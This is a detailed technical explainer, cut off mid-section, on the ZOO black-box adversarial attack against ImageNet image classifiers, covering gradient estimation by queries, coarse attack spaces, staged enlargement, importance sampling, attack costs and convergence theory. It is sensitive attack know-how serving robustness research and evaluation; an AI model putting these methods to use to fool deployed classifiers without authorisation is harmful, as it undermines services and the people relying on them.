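# Scaling black-box adversarial attacks to ImageNet-sized networks: smaller attack spaces, coarse-to-fine search and importance sampling

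## Black-box attacks and why they become expensive on large images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model misjudges it, while a person notices little or nothing. The standard test case is the image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing of the network's internals and can only submit images, read the answers, and adjust the images in response. Each submission is a query. On a photograph of ordinary size, the most direct method uses over half a million queries before it alters the image at all. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) aims to reduce that number. Its attack, zeroth order optimization, searches a reduced set of alterations, enlarges the set in stages, and directs more queries to the parts of the image that seem to matter most.

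Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely visible change could make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, caused the same kind of error in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with changes about as small as the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They attributed the effect to the number of inputs. If a model is roughly linear, with n inputs and weights of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the right direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Small changes to a larger image can therefore move the output further, but an attacker who doesn't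 already know the right direction for each input has more directions to find.

### What the attacker can see

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit queries. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker receives the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker receives only the predicted label.

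Commercial services do not always fit neatly into these two categories. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, noted that Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few top classes, and that these did not sum to one, while Google Photos returned labels without scores. In their tests on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network from 2015, their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries per image when it had all the class probabilities, and 2.7 million when it had only the top label.

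Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen beforehand. Inception-v3 has 1,000 classes, so 999 of them count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. ZOO has an untargeted and a targeted version, both score-based. The targeted version needs the chosen class's score from the first query, when that class may rank far outside the top ten, so a service like Google Cloud Vision does not supply the scores it needs.

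### The attack as an optimization problem

An attacker wants a wrong answer and a small change at the same time. Taken literally, this means finding the smallest perturbation for which the network outputs the chosen class. Optimization methods handle that condition badly, because the predicted label stays constant across most small changes and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded, and added it to the quantity to be minimized. Chen and colleagues kept this form. For an original image x₀ and a target class t, the problem is to

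minimize ‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · f(x, t)

over all images x whose values lie between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared L2 distortion: square the change to each value and add up the squares. The second is a penalty that lasts until the network classifies x as t. The constant c sets the exchange rate between them. Carlini and Wagner found, for one choice of f, that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, at the price of more distortion. A careful attacker therefore repeats the whole attack with different values of c. Chen and colleagues did this on small images, with up to nine rounds of search. On Inception-v3 they fixed c at 10, because the search cost too much.

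Carlini and Wagner computed f from the logits, the raw class scores that a final step called softmax turns into probabilities. A black-box attacker does not receive the logits. ZOO's loss uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

f(x, t) = max{ [max over i ≠ t of log Fᵢ(x)] − log Fₜ(x), −κ }

Here Fᵢ(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class i, so the square bracket picks out the target's strongest rival. The number κ is an optional safety margin. Chen and colleagues set it to zero, which means that the loss falls to zero when the target class draws level with its strongest rival, and goes no lower. From then on only the distortion is left to reduce. For an untargeted attack the roles swap, with t₀ as the correct class:

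f(x) = max{ log Fₜ₀(x) − [max over i ≠ t₀ of log Fᵢ(x)], −κ }

The logarithm is there because a well-trained network often puts nearly all the probability on one class. For one ZOO test image of a bagel, Inception-v3 initially gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0% and the target class, "grand piano", 0.0006%. If a small change to the image doubles the piano's probability, the gap between the two classes shrinks only from 0.969994 to 0.969988 in raw probabilities, but from about 12.0 to 11.3 in natural logarithms.

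The difference between the logarithms of two softmax probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the normalizing term cancels. An attacker who receives the probabilities at full precision can therefore compute Carlini and Wagner's white-box loss without seeing the logits. If a service rounds its scores to two decimals, the piano's score becomes zero and the attacker loses this advantage.

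Later attacks still use the logarithm from ZOO's loss. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) bases its reward on that loss and tests its attack with and without the logarithm on 200 small images. The attack averaged 107 queries with the logarithm and 579 without it. Its search method has little in common with ZOO's, so the benefit does not seem to depend on how the attacker searches.

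### Counting the queries

To lower the loss, the attacker needs to know how it changes with each value in the image. This takes little computation with white-box access, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, gives the slope for every input value in a single backward pass.

Without that access the attacker can estimate each slope by trial. Nudge one value up by a small amount h and query the model, nudge it down by h and query again, then divide the difference by the distance between the two points:

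ĝᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / (2h)

The vector eᵢ has a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so only the i-th value changes. This estimate is called the symmetric finite difference. Its error shrinks with the square of h until h is so small that rounding error dominates. Chen and colleagues used h = 0.0001, roughly a fortieth of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the attacker must be able to submit values more precise than an ordinary image file can store.

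Each slope costs two queries, and the full gradient costs two queries per input value:

| Input | Values | Queries for one full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 1,568 |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Colour image, 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 24,576 |
| Inception-v3 input, 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | 536,406 |

The last figure is the number of queries needed for one step of gradient descent, and an attack may take hundreds of steps. According to Chen and colleagues, one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds per query, with queries sent one at a time, the first step takes an hour and a half. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries for a commercial image classifier. At that rate, attacking a single image costs nearly $1,300 for one gradient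 and more than $125,000 for a hundred steps.

The same approach is workable on CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail-sized photographs in ten classes. ZOO estimates the slopes for a batch of 128 values, updates those values, and moves on to another batch without waiting for a full gradient. Chen and colleagues gave it 1,000 such rounds for each setting of c, enough to visit every value about forty times, and needed none of their three remedies for large images. The attack fooled the network in all the untargeted trials and 96.8% of the targeted ones, with average untargeted distortion only about a tenth above that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. On Inception-v3, 1,000 rounds without the remedies would reach at most 48% of the values, once each, because the input is 87 times larger and the number of rounds needed to cover it grows in proportion.

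A variant that needs fewer queries compares each nudged image with the unchanged one, which takes one query per value plus one for the original. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives a count of 268,204 queries for Inception-v3 on that basis, about half of 536,406 but still the same order of magnitude. The paper's more useful result is that an attacker does not need the whole gradient. A one-step attack given the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, so that about 60% of the signs were right overall, still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. An attack can therefore succeed with a rough gradient estimate, so the number of queries needed for a full estimate is not a lower bound on the number an attack needs.

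### The earlier route: train a surrogate

Before ZOO, attackers usually got around the missing gradient by training a substitute network whose gradient they could compute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent a small set of images to the target, recorded the labels, and trained their own network to reproduce them. They then used the substitute's gradients to generate more images near the places where its output changed fastest, had the target label those too, and trained again. Finally, they attacked the substitute with white-box methods and sent the resulting images to the target. Against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, a substitute whose training began with 100 hand-drawn digits produced images that the target misclassified 78.72% of the time. The rate was 84.24% when training began with 150 MNIST test images.

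Each round doubles the number of labelled images, so six rounds turned the 100 digits into 6,400. For traffic signs at CIFAR-10 size, Papernot and colleagues began with up to 1,000 images because the inputs were larger, and six doublings bring that to up to 64,000. They proposed a sampling scheme to slow the growth. The method also has an advantage over ZOO, because the attacker trains the surrogate once and can then use it to attack any number of images, whereas ZOO starts from scratch on each one.

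Chen and colleagues thought the surrogate attack impractical for Inception-v3, because the surrogate would need a capacity comparable to the target's and training it would take a very large amount of labelled data. They did not test this, and their ImageNet comparison has no result for the surrogate attack. They did test two surrogate attacks on CIFAR-10, where the better one succeeded on 76.1% of untargeted trials and 11.48% of targeted ones, well behind ZOO on both.

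An attacker also does not have to train the surrogate from the target's answers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial images for ImageNet networks that others had already trained, then tested them on other such networks. Untargeted images fooled the second network in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted images made on a single network almost never produced the intended class on another, but images made against several networks at once did so much more often. The successful untargeted images had large changes, with a root-mean-square average of around 23 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and images with changes below 2 transferred poorly. ZOO's successful untargeted images on Inception-v3 have changes averaging about 0.6 on that scale. So in 2017, querying the target directly made the most sense for an attacker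 who wanted a specific wrong answer or a barely visible change.

### What an inefficient attack does to a robustness test

People often measure robustness by attacking a model and counting the failures. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) warned in *AutoZOOM* that black-box attacks which waste queries "may give a false sense of model robustness". Krone and colleagues describe a limit of 10,000 queries per image as common practice, and *STROKE* (2026) uses the same limit. The symmetric finite difference takes two queries per value, so within that limit it can estimate slopes for only 5,000 values, less than 2% of an Inception-v3 input image. If the attack then fails, the failure shows a limit of the attack but is almost no evidence that the network is robust.

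A developer who has the model can avoid this by using its gradients, but an outside auditor who can only query it can't, and neither can a company that wants to know what it would take for an outsider to break its service. Researchers have made the same kind of mistake even with full access to the model. NIST describes a history of defenses that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, including 13 that a single team circumvented.

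Inception-v3 is still a common benchmark because so many earlier results refer to it, but it is old by 2026 standards. Recent studies usually add vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Krone and colleagues attacked both Inception-v3 and a transformer, ViT-B/16, and the better attack depended on the network. The older Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3, compared with 66 for their attack, but 102 on ViT-B/16, compared with 79. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) covers a wider range of newer designs and keeps Inception-v3 for its transfer tests. The images in that study measure 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, so estimating a full gradient would still take 301,056 queries.

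## The 2017 method step by step

ZOO's batch-by-batch updating is a form of coordinate descent, where each coordinate is one variable of the problem. Covering a 299 × 299 image once takes as many queries as estimating a full gradient, but ZOO first changes the image after 256 queries instead of waiting for all the slopes, as gradient descent does. Each later estimate then starts from an image that earlier updates have improved. Chen and colleagues compare this to training a network by updating it after a few examples instead of after the whole dataset. Coordinate descent also lets the attacker choose which values to use queries on, as ZOO does for large images.

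### One iteration

The basic attack repeats four steps:

1. Draw 128 coordinates at random.
2. Estimate the slope of the loss along each one with the symmetric finite difference.
3. Convert each slope into a step, using an update rule called ADAM.
4. Apply all 128 steps at once.

The loss in step 2 is the full objective, so the slope reflects the distortion as well as the network's output. In principle, ZOO needs only one coordinate per iteration, which takes two queries. Chen and colleagues use 128 at once because a graphics processor evaluates images more efficiently in batches. However, they estimate all 128 slopes at the same image, so the slopes do not account for how the changes affect one another.

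A slope gives the direction of a step but not its length. ADAM, a standard rule for training neural networks, sets the length from the coordinate's own history. For each coordinate i it stores a running average of the slopes, Mᵢ, a running average of their squares, vᵢ, and a count Tᵢ of the updates so far. When a new estimate ĝᵢ arrives, the rule is

Mᵢ ← 0.9 Mᵢ + 0.1 ĝᵢ

vᵢ ← 0.999 vᵢ + 0.001 ĝᵢ²

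xᵢ ← xᵢ − η · M̂ᵢ / √v̂ᵢ

where M̂ᵢ = Mᵢ / (1 − 0.9^Tᵢ) and v̂ᵢ = vᵢ / (1 − 0.999^Tᵢ). These two divisions correct for the fact that both averages start at zero and would otherwise be too small at first. A tiny constant in the denominator of the step prevents division by zero.

On a coordinate's first update, the corrected averages are ĝᵢ and ĝᵢ², so the step has length η however steep the slope is. For Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues set η to 0.002, about half a brightness step in an 8-bit image. If the second slope is equally large but opposite in sign, the next step is only about a twentieth as long. ADAM moves a value far only when its slopes keep the same sign, which suits an attack that works from rough estimates. In the experiments, ADAM clearly outperformed plain gradient steps.

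Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which sets the length of the step from the curvature of the loss. The curvature along coordinate i is approximately

Hᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / h²

ZOO already has two of these three loss values from the slope estimate. The third, f(x), is the same for all 128 coordinates, so estimating the curvatures takes one extra query per iteration. The step is −η · ĝᵢ / Hᵢ. Where the curvature is zero or negative, Newton's formula would divide by zero or step toward higher loss, so ZOO uses −η · ĝᵢ instead.

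The Newton variant did somewhat worse. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it succeeded about as often as ADAM (97.0% against 96.8%), but its mean L2 distortion was higher, at 0.542 against 0.399. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap, but rounding may contribute to it. If the model computes in single precision, with about seven significant digits, a loss near 12 carries an error of roughly a millionth. With h at 0.0001, dividing that error by 2h gives an error of about 0.005 in the slope, while dividing it by h² gives an error of about 100 in the curvature. In the notes to their code, Chen and colleagues recommend ADAM with tuned settings for most purposes and describe Newton's method as more stable close to the optimum.

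The steps must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues wrote each value as (1 + tanh w)/2, which always stays in that range, and searched over w. This failed on MNIST because most pixels in a scanned digit are almost pure black or white. The tanh curve is nearly flat near those extremes, so a small change in w hardly changes the pixel, and the estimated slope is too small to distinguish from rounding error. For MNIST, they searched over the pixel values directly and reset any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

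### Searching a smaller space

This loop is enough for thumbnails. For Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues kept the loop and changed the variables it works on. They replaced the perturbation x − x₀, with its p = 268,203 free values, by D(y), where y has only m values and D is a fixed rule that turns them into a full-size perturbation. The problem becomes

minimize ‖D(y)‖₂² + c · f(x₀ + D(y), t)

over all y for which x₀ + D(y) stays between 0 and 1. The photograph keeps its full resolution, and the attack still measures distortion at full size. Only the perturbation is coarse.

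The 2017 method uses bilinear interpolation, the ordinary way to enlarge a picture, as D. If y is a 32 × 32 × 3 image, D places its values on a grid across the 299 × 299 frame, about nine pixels apart, and fills each pixel in between with a weighted average of the four nearest grid points. That leaves 3,072 variables, one for every 87 values in the input. Visiting each once takes 24 iterations, compared with 2,096 for the full image.

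Nudging one value of y changes a patch of the picture about 19 pixels wide, or some 350 pixels in one colour channel, most strongly at the centre and less towards the edges. Because D is linear, the chain rule gives the slope that ZOO measures:

∂f/∂yₖ = Σᵢ Dᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here Dᵢₖ is the weight with which grid point k contributes to pixel value i. The slope for a grid point is therefore a weighted sum of the slopes of all the pixels around it, with weights that add up to about 87. If neighbouring pixels all push the loss in the same direction, one pair of queries measures their combined effect, which can be up to 87 times that of one pixel. If their slopes alternate in sign, they largely cancel and the attacker learns almost nothing from the two queries.

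The method therefore assumes that smooth perturbations are enough to fool the network. A pattern that flips from one pixel to the next is outside the reduced space, so the attack cannot find it however many queries it makes. A white-box attack can use such patterns. Whether this restriction matters depends on the network and the image, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of the gradient is smooth. They noted that D could take other forms, linear or nonlinear, such as the discrete cosine transform, which builds images from cosine waves of different frequencies.

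### Enlarging the space in stages

If y has few values, the search is fast, but the space may contain no successful perturbation. A larger space is more likely to contain one, but the attacker may run out of queries before finding it. For large images and difficult attacks, Chen and colleagues proposed starting with a small y and enlarging it during the attack, from 32 × 32 × 3 to 64 × 64 × 3 and then to 128 × 128 × 3.

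At each enlargement the attack carries its current solution over. In their notation, the new starting point is

yⱼ = Dⱼ⁻¹( Dⱼ₋₁( yⱼ₋₁ ) )

The attack builds the full-size perturbation from the old y, then finds the new, larger y that reproduces it. With image scaling, this means resizing y from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64. The image and its loss stay almost the same, but four values now control the area that one controlled before, and each can change separately.

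Chen and colleagues describe the moment for enlarging y as the point where the loss has almost stopped falling. In their one run with all the techniques, the targeted attack on the bagel photograph, they set the moments in advance, at iterations 2,000 and 10,000 of 20,000. According to Chen and colleagues, a user who wants a different schedule has to edit the source code. It therefore seems that the attacker watches for the stall when choosing a schedule, and that the program does not detect it. With 256 queries per iteration, that schedule works out as follows:

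| Iterations | Attack space | Variables | Slope estimates | Queries | Average updates per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 83 |
| 2,001–10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 1,024,000 | 2,048,000 | 83 |
| 10,001–20,000 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 1,280,000 | 2,560,000 | 26 |

The first two stages give each variable the same number of updates, because the second space is four times as large and its stage lasts four times as long. The last stage would need 32,000 iterations to match that, but it runs for 10,000. The attack never searches the full input space. Even the largest y has only 18% as many values as the input, with a grid point about every 2.3 pixels.

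The run makes 2.56 million updates, or fewer than ten per input value if they were spread over all 268,203. ADAM's average of past slopes gives most of its weight to about the last ten, so the attack would end at about the time a typical input value's average became useful.

These figures strongly support using a smaller space, but they support stages less strongly. An attacker who searched the 128 × 128 × 3 space from the first iteration would average 52 updates per variable, twice as many as the last stage provides. Stages help only if a coarse solution is a good starting point for a finer search. If it is, the attack saves many queries, because changing an area controlled by one value in the smallest y takes 16 values in the largest, each with its own pair of queries. If the coarse solution is poor, the next stage starts with its distortion and must use queries to undo it. Chen and colleagues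 tested the stages only on the bagel image, where the attack failed without them.

### Updating some coordinates more often

In the largest of the three spaces, drawing coordinates evenly means visiting each one only once every 384 iterations, and many of those visits contribute little to the attack. Chen and colleagues expected values in the corners of a photograph to matter less than values near the main object, so they used the perturbation found so far to locate the important areas.

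To compute the sampling probabilities, the attack takes the absolute size of each change in y and divides each colour channel into regions. It replaces every value in a region with the largest one there (max-pooling) and stretches the map to the size of the new attack space. It then divides the map by its total to get the probabilities for drawing the next 128 coordinates. If the largest change is 0.04 in one region and 0.01 in another, the attack is four times as likely to draw a given coordinate in the first region as one in the second. Because the attack uses the maximum, one large change raises the chances of every coordinate in its region, including those the attack has hardly tried.

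Each colour channel has its own map. On the bagel, the changes in red were larger than those in green or blue, so the attack then drew more red values. The search in the smallest space had not succeeded, but Chen and colleagues still used its perturbation to guide where the attack searched in the next space.

Chen and colleagues leave some details unclear. They write of dividing the image into "8×8 regions" in the text, but give 4 × 4 max-pooling in the caption to the bagel figure. The two agree if "8×8 regions" means an eight-by-eight grid, because each region of a 32 × 32 map is then four values wide. A later adaptation of the attack, Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization*, fits that reading because, within a stage, it sets the width of a region to one eighth that of the attack space. Chen and colleagues also say in one place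 that they update the probabilities every few iterations, and in another that they do so after each iteration. The adaptation recomputes them after each iteration, from the size of the current perturbation.

In statistics, importance sampling means drawing some cases more often and giving each of them less weight, so that the average still comes out right. ZOO skips the reweighting because it isn't estimating an average, and a step that lowers the loss is useful however often the attack draws that coordinate. The uneven draws only change how the attack divides its updates among the coordinates. If a quarter of the variables in the last stage had three times the probability of the rest, they would receive about 52 updates each, and the others about 17.

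The technique assumes that the values which have changed most so far are the ones most worth changing next. This is less obvious with ADAM, because the length of its steps depends little on how steep the slope is. A value with a shallow but consistent slope changes about as much as one with a steep slope. The size of a past change therefore mainly reflects how consistently the slope pointed one way, and is a weaker sign of how much the change lowered the loss. A region that gets more draws also has more chances to change, which leads to still more draws there.

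That feedback is a good reason to leave the rule off in the smallest space. Chen and colleagues leave it off because they want to search that space thoroughly, and an even draw reaches every coordinate once in 24 iterations. Applying the rule from the start would also permanently exclude many regions. The attack begins with a perturbation of zero, so after the first iteration only 128 of the 3,072 values have changed. With 64 regions in each of three channels, about half of the 192 regions would contain no change, so the formula would give them a probability of zero and the attack would never draw from them. After 2,000 iterations of even sampling, practically every region contains some change, and the rule can rank them without excluding any.

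Holistic AI's adaptation reintroduces the problem in the larger spaces. Each time it enlarges the space, it resets its record of changes to zero. It then computes new probabilities after the next iteration, when only one batch of coordinates has changed.

### Starting ADAM afresh after the first success

Before the attack succeeds, the classification penalty dominates the loss, and the distortion usually grows as the image moves towards the target class. Once the penalty reaches zero, the attack should remove as much distortion as it can while still succeeding.

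Chen and colleagues found that ADAM was slow to switch from changing the classification to reducing the distortion. It kept raising the target's probability after this had stopped lowering the loss, and it reduced the distortion inefficiently. They blamed outdated running averages. Under the attack's schedule, each coordinate in the last stage is updated on average once every 384 iterations, so the last ten slopes in its running average go back more than 3,000 iterations. Just after the first success, nearly all of these slopes date from before the attack had changed the classification.

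To fix this, they erase ADAM's stored averages the first time the penalty reaches zero. Each coordinate's next step then depends only on its current slope, and the reset takes no queries. On the bagel, it lowered the final distortion slightly. Holistic AI's adaptation also clears the averages at every enlargement, which makes sense because the new variables don't correspond one to one to the old ones.

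### The first test on ImageNet

The run with all the techniques covered a single image. Chen and colleagues' broader test on Inception-v3 was untargeted and simpler. They took 150 photographs from the ImageNet test set, skipped those the network already misclassified, and attacked the rest in the 32 × 32 × 3 space, without enlarging it or using importance sampling. They left out photographs smaller than 299 × 299 so that every image had real detail at the network's input size. Each attack ran for at most 1,500 iterations, with c fixed at 10. The command they published for this test also switches on the ADAM reset.

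| Attack on Inception-v3, untargeted | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 100% | 0.373 |
| ZOO with ADAM, black-box | 88.9% | 1.199 |

No whole number of images out of 150 gives 88.9%, so the rate probably excludes the misclassified images, which were skipped.

ZOO estimates 192,000 slopes in 1,500 iterations, using 384,000 queries. That is less than three quarters of the queries needed to estimate one full gradient. It updates each of its 3,072 variables 62 times on average, whereas the same number of updates in the full space would not have reached every value once. This is a persuasive first demonstration, because an attacker who could change the image only through a coarse grid fooled a large network on most photographs, with changes that Chen and colleagues judged invisible to the eye.

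The test doesn't show how much of this came from the smaller space, because Chen and colleagues did not run the same attack without it on these images. It also doesn't explain why ZOO's distortion was more than three times that of the white-box attack, when the two were close on CIFAR-10, where the attack space was not reduced. The coarse grid may force the attack to change more than it needs to, or 1,500 iterations may be too few to remove the excess. Chen and colleagues expected more iterations to improve both the success rate and the distortion. Either cause could also explain the failures. One of these was the bagel image, which Chen and colleagues judged hard to attack because ZOO had failed on it. They then chose it for the targeted run, where ZOO succeeded, but with both larger spaces and more than ten times as many iterations.

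An untargeted attack took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the 20,000-iteration run took about 260. Those times are practical for an attacker who owns a copy of the model. For an attacker who pays a service by the query, at the $2.40 per thousand that Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, the untargeted attack costs about $920 per image and the 20,000-iteration run, which uses 5.12 million queries, about $12,300. The untargeted attack's query limit is also 38 times the 10,000 queries per image that later studies commonly allow. Checking for success after each iteration can take one more query, which increases the total by less than half a percent.

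ZOO needs many of these queries because it estimates one coordinate at a time. In 2018, Tu and colleagues, including several of ZOO's inventors, replaced this step with estimates along random directions through the whole attack space. They kept bilinear resizing as one of two ways to shrink that space and reported at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO on average.

### ZOO in later software

Chen and colleagues' code has been read-only since July 2024, but other libraries still offer the attack. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defenses in Python, keeps several of the original settings as defaults: 128 coordinates at a time, nudges of 0.0001, and both resizing and importance sampling switched on. But it runs only ten iterations by default, which allows 1,280 slope estimates, too few to visit even half of the 3,072 variables in the smallest space. It also starts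 with c at 0.001, where the Inception-v3 experiments used 10, and does not search for a better value by default. An attack with these defaults on an ImageNet network will usually fail, whether or not the network is robust.

Holistic AI's adaptation departs further from the 2017 method. With resizing on, it shrinks both the photograph and the perturbation to 32 × 32, so the network receives a blurred enlargement. The original attack leaves the photograph at full resolution. The adaptation also computes the loss from raw probabilities instead of their logarithms. By default, it updates one coordinate at a time for 20 iterations, with nudges of 0.2, 2,000 times the original size.

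## What theory says about dimension and query cost

In zeroth-order optimization, which works without gradients, the number of steps an optimizer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. ZOO's smaller attack space should therefore require fewer queries, as long as it still contains enough of the directions that lower the loss. On Inception-v3, ZOO's smallest space captures just over 1% of the gradient's squared length, which is enough.

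### Slopes in random directions

Most of the theory concerns a different estimate from ZOO's. Instead of nudging one value, the attacker draws a random direction u, which changes all d values at once, and measures the slope along it:

ĝ = u · [ f(x + βu) − f(x) ] / β

Here β is the size of the nudge. The fraction is the slope along u, and multiplying it by u gives a vector that points in a direction that increases f. If u has length 1, the average of ĝ over all directions is the true gradient divided by d, so multiplying by d makes the estimate correct on average. An attacker can also average the estimates from q directions, which takes q + 1 queries because they all use the same f(x).

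Natural evolution strategies (NES) is essentially the same estimate with directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* bases its attack on NES.

### How the number of steps grows

After multiplication by d, the estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate is usually much too long. Its expected squared length is d times the gradient's squared length. Nesterov (2011) proved a nearly identical bound for Gaussian directions in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, with d + 4 in place of d.

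This factor leads to the best-known rate. Suppose gradient descent starts within distance R of the best point and uses noisy gradients whose expected squared length is at most G². After T steps, its expected error is of order RG/√T. Replacing G² with dG² gives RG√(d/T), so reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps proportional to d/ε².

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved this rate for convex (bowl-shaped) functions whose gradient changes gradually. The proof assumes that the search stays inside a bounded region and that, if the function values are noisy, both values in a pair carry the same noise. With a well-chosen step size, the main term of the error is then at most 2RG√(d/T). They also proved that, once T exceeds d, no method using two function values per step can guarantee an error below RG√(d/T)/24 on every such problem,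 so the rate can improve by at most a constant factor.

An ordinary classifier meets the condition on noise because it always returns the same scores for the same image. If a service added fresh noise to every answer, the two values in a pair would contain different noise. Duchi and colleagues showed that with only one function value per draw of the noise, the number of steps can grow with d² in the worst case.

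A network's loss isn't convex, so the result in Ghadimi and Lan's *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013) fits attacks more closely. It doesn't assume convexity, but it still requires the gradient to change gradually. Its guarantee is weaker because it bounds only the squared length of the gradient, at a point drawn at random from the optimizer's path. A short gradient means that the search has reached a flat part of the loss, but the image there may or may not be a successful adversarial image.

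| Result | Function | What shrinks | Rate | Steps for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | Convex, bounded slope | Loss above the minimum | √(d/T) | d/ε² |
| Nesterov | Convex, gradual gradient | Loss above the minimum | d/T | d/ε |
| Nesterov, accelerated | Convex, gradual gradient | Loss above the minimum | d²/T² | d/√ε |
| Duchi and colleagues | Convex, gradual gradient, noisy | Loss above the minimum | √(d/T) | d/ε² |
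| Ghadimi and Lan | Non-convex, gradual gradient, noisy | Squared gradient length | √(d/T) | d/ε² |
| Ghadimi and Lan | Non-convex, gradual gradient, exact | Squared gradient length | d/T | d/ε |

The rates differ, but the number of steps is proportional to d in every row. Nesterov and Spokoiny's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, the journal version of Nesterov's paper, has the same main conclusion that these methods usually need at most d times as many steps as gradient descent.

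Tu and colleagues cite the √(d/T) rate as a reason to shrink the attack space in AutoZOOM. For a classifier that returns exact scores, the rate in the last row of the table fits better. Under either rate, going from 268,203 variables to 3,072 divides the number of steps in the guarantee by 87. However, the guarantee then covers only coarse perturbations, and a much better perturbation may lie outside that set.

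The assumption that the gradient changes gradually is also only approximately true. Many image classifiers are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and ZOO's loss adds another jump wherever the strongest competing class changes. For functions with such kinks, Nesterov's bound for finite differences rises from d times as many steps as gradient descent to d² times as many. Duchi and colleagues avoided most of this increase by randomly shifting the starting point of each measurement, so that it rarely lands next to a kink. This introduces an extra factor of √(log d) in the error.

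### AutoZOOM's error bound

Tu and colleagues also analysed the accuracy of a single gradient estimate. They multiply the random-direction estimate by an adjustable number b and average it over q directions to get ḡ. Their Theorem 1 bounds the expected squared error:

E‖ḡ − ∇f‖² ≤ 4 · [ b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d² ] · ‖∇f‖² + [(2q + 1)/q] · b²β²L²

Here L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. The last term comes from using a nudge of finite size, and a small β makes it negligible. Tu and colleagues set β to 1/d.

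The first bracket shows a trade-off. With b = d the estimate is correct on average, so the term (b − d)²/d² vanishes, but the term b²/(dq) grows to d/q, which is enormous when there are few directions. A smaller b shortens the estimate and reduces its random error, at the price of making it too short on average. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best compromise:

b* = dq / (2q + d)

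At that value the bracket equals 1 − q/(2q + d). When q is much smaller than d, b* is close to q, so Tu and colleagues set b = q. They use a single direction per step until the attack first succeeds, then more directions to reduce the distortion. The choice of b matters little in their attack, because a constant factor in the slopes doesn't change ADAM's steps.

With one direction in a space of 3,072 variables, the bracket is 0.9997. Multiplied by the 4 in front, it allows a squared error almost four times the squared length of the gradient. Guessing a gradient of zero takes no queries and gives a squared error equal to the squared length. The bracket never falls below one half, so even with more directions the bound is at least twice the squared length, and the theorem never guarantees that an estimate is more accurate than guessing zero.

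Part of the problem is the proof, which several times replaces a squared sum with twice the sum of the squares. For a vanishingly small β, the error can be worked out exactly. The best b is then dq/(d + q − 1), and the squared error is

[ 1 − q/(d + q − 1) ] · ‖∇f‖²

This is always better than guessing zero, but with few directions the improvement is small. One direction in 3,072 dimensions removes 0.03% of the squared error, and 100 directions remove about 3%.

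### Why poor estimates are enough

An attack needs only a direction that lowers the loss. A random direction u always provides one, because if the loss rises along u, it falls along −u.

How much it falls depends on the angle between the step and the gradient. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step of the best length is guaranteed to lower the loss by

cos²θ · ‖∇f‖² / (2L)

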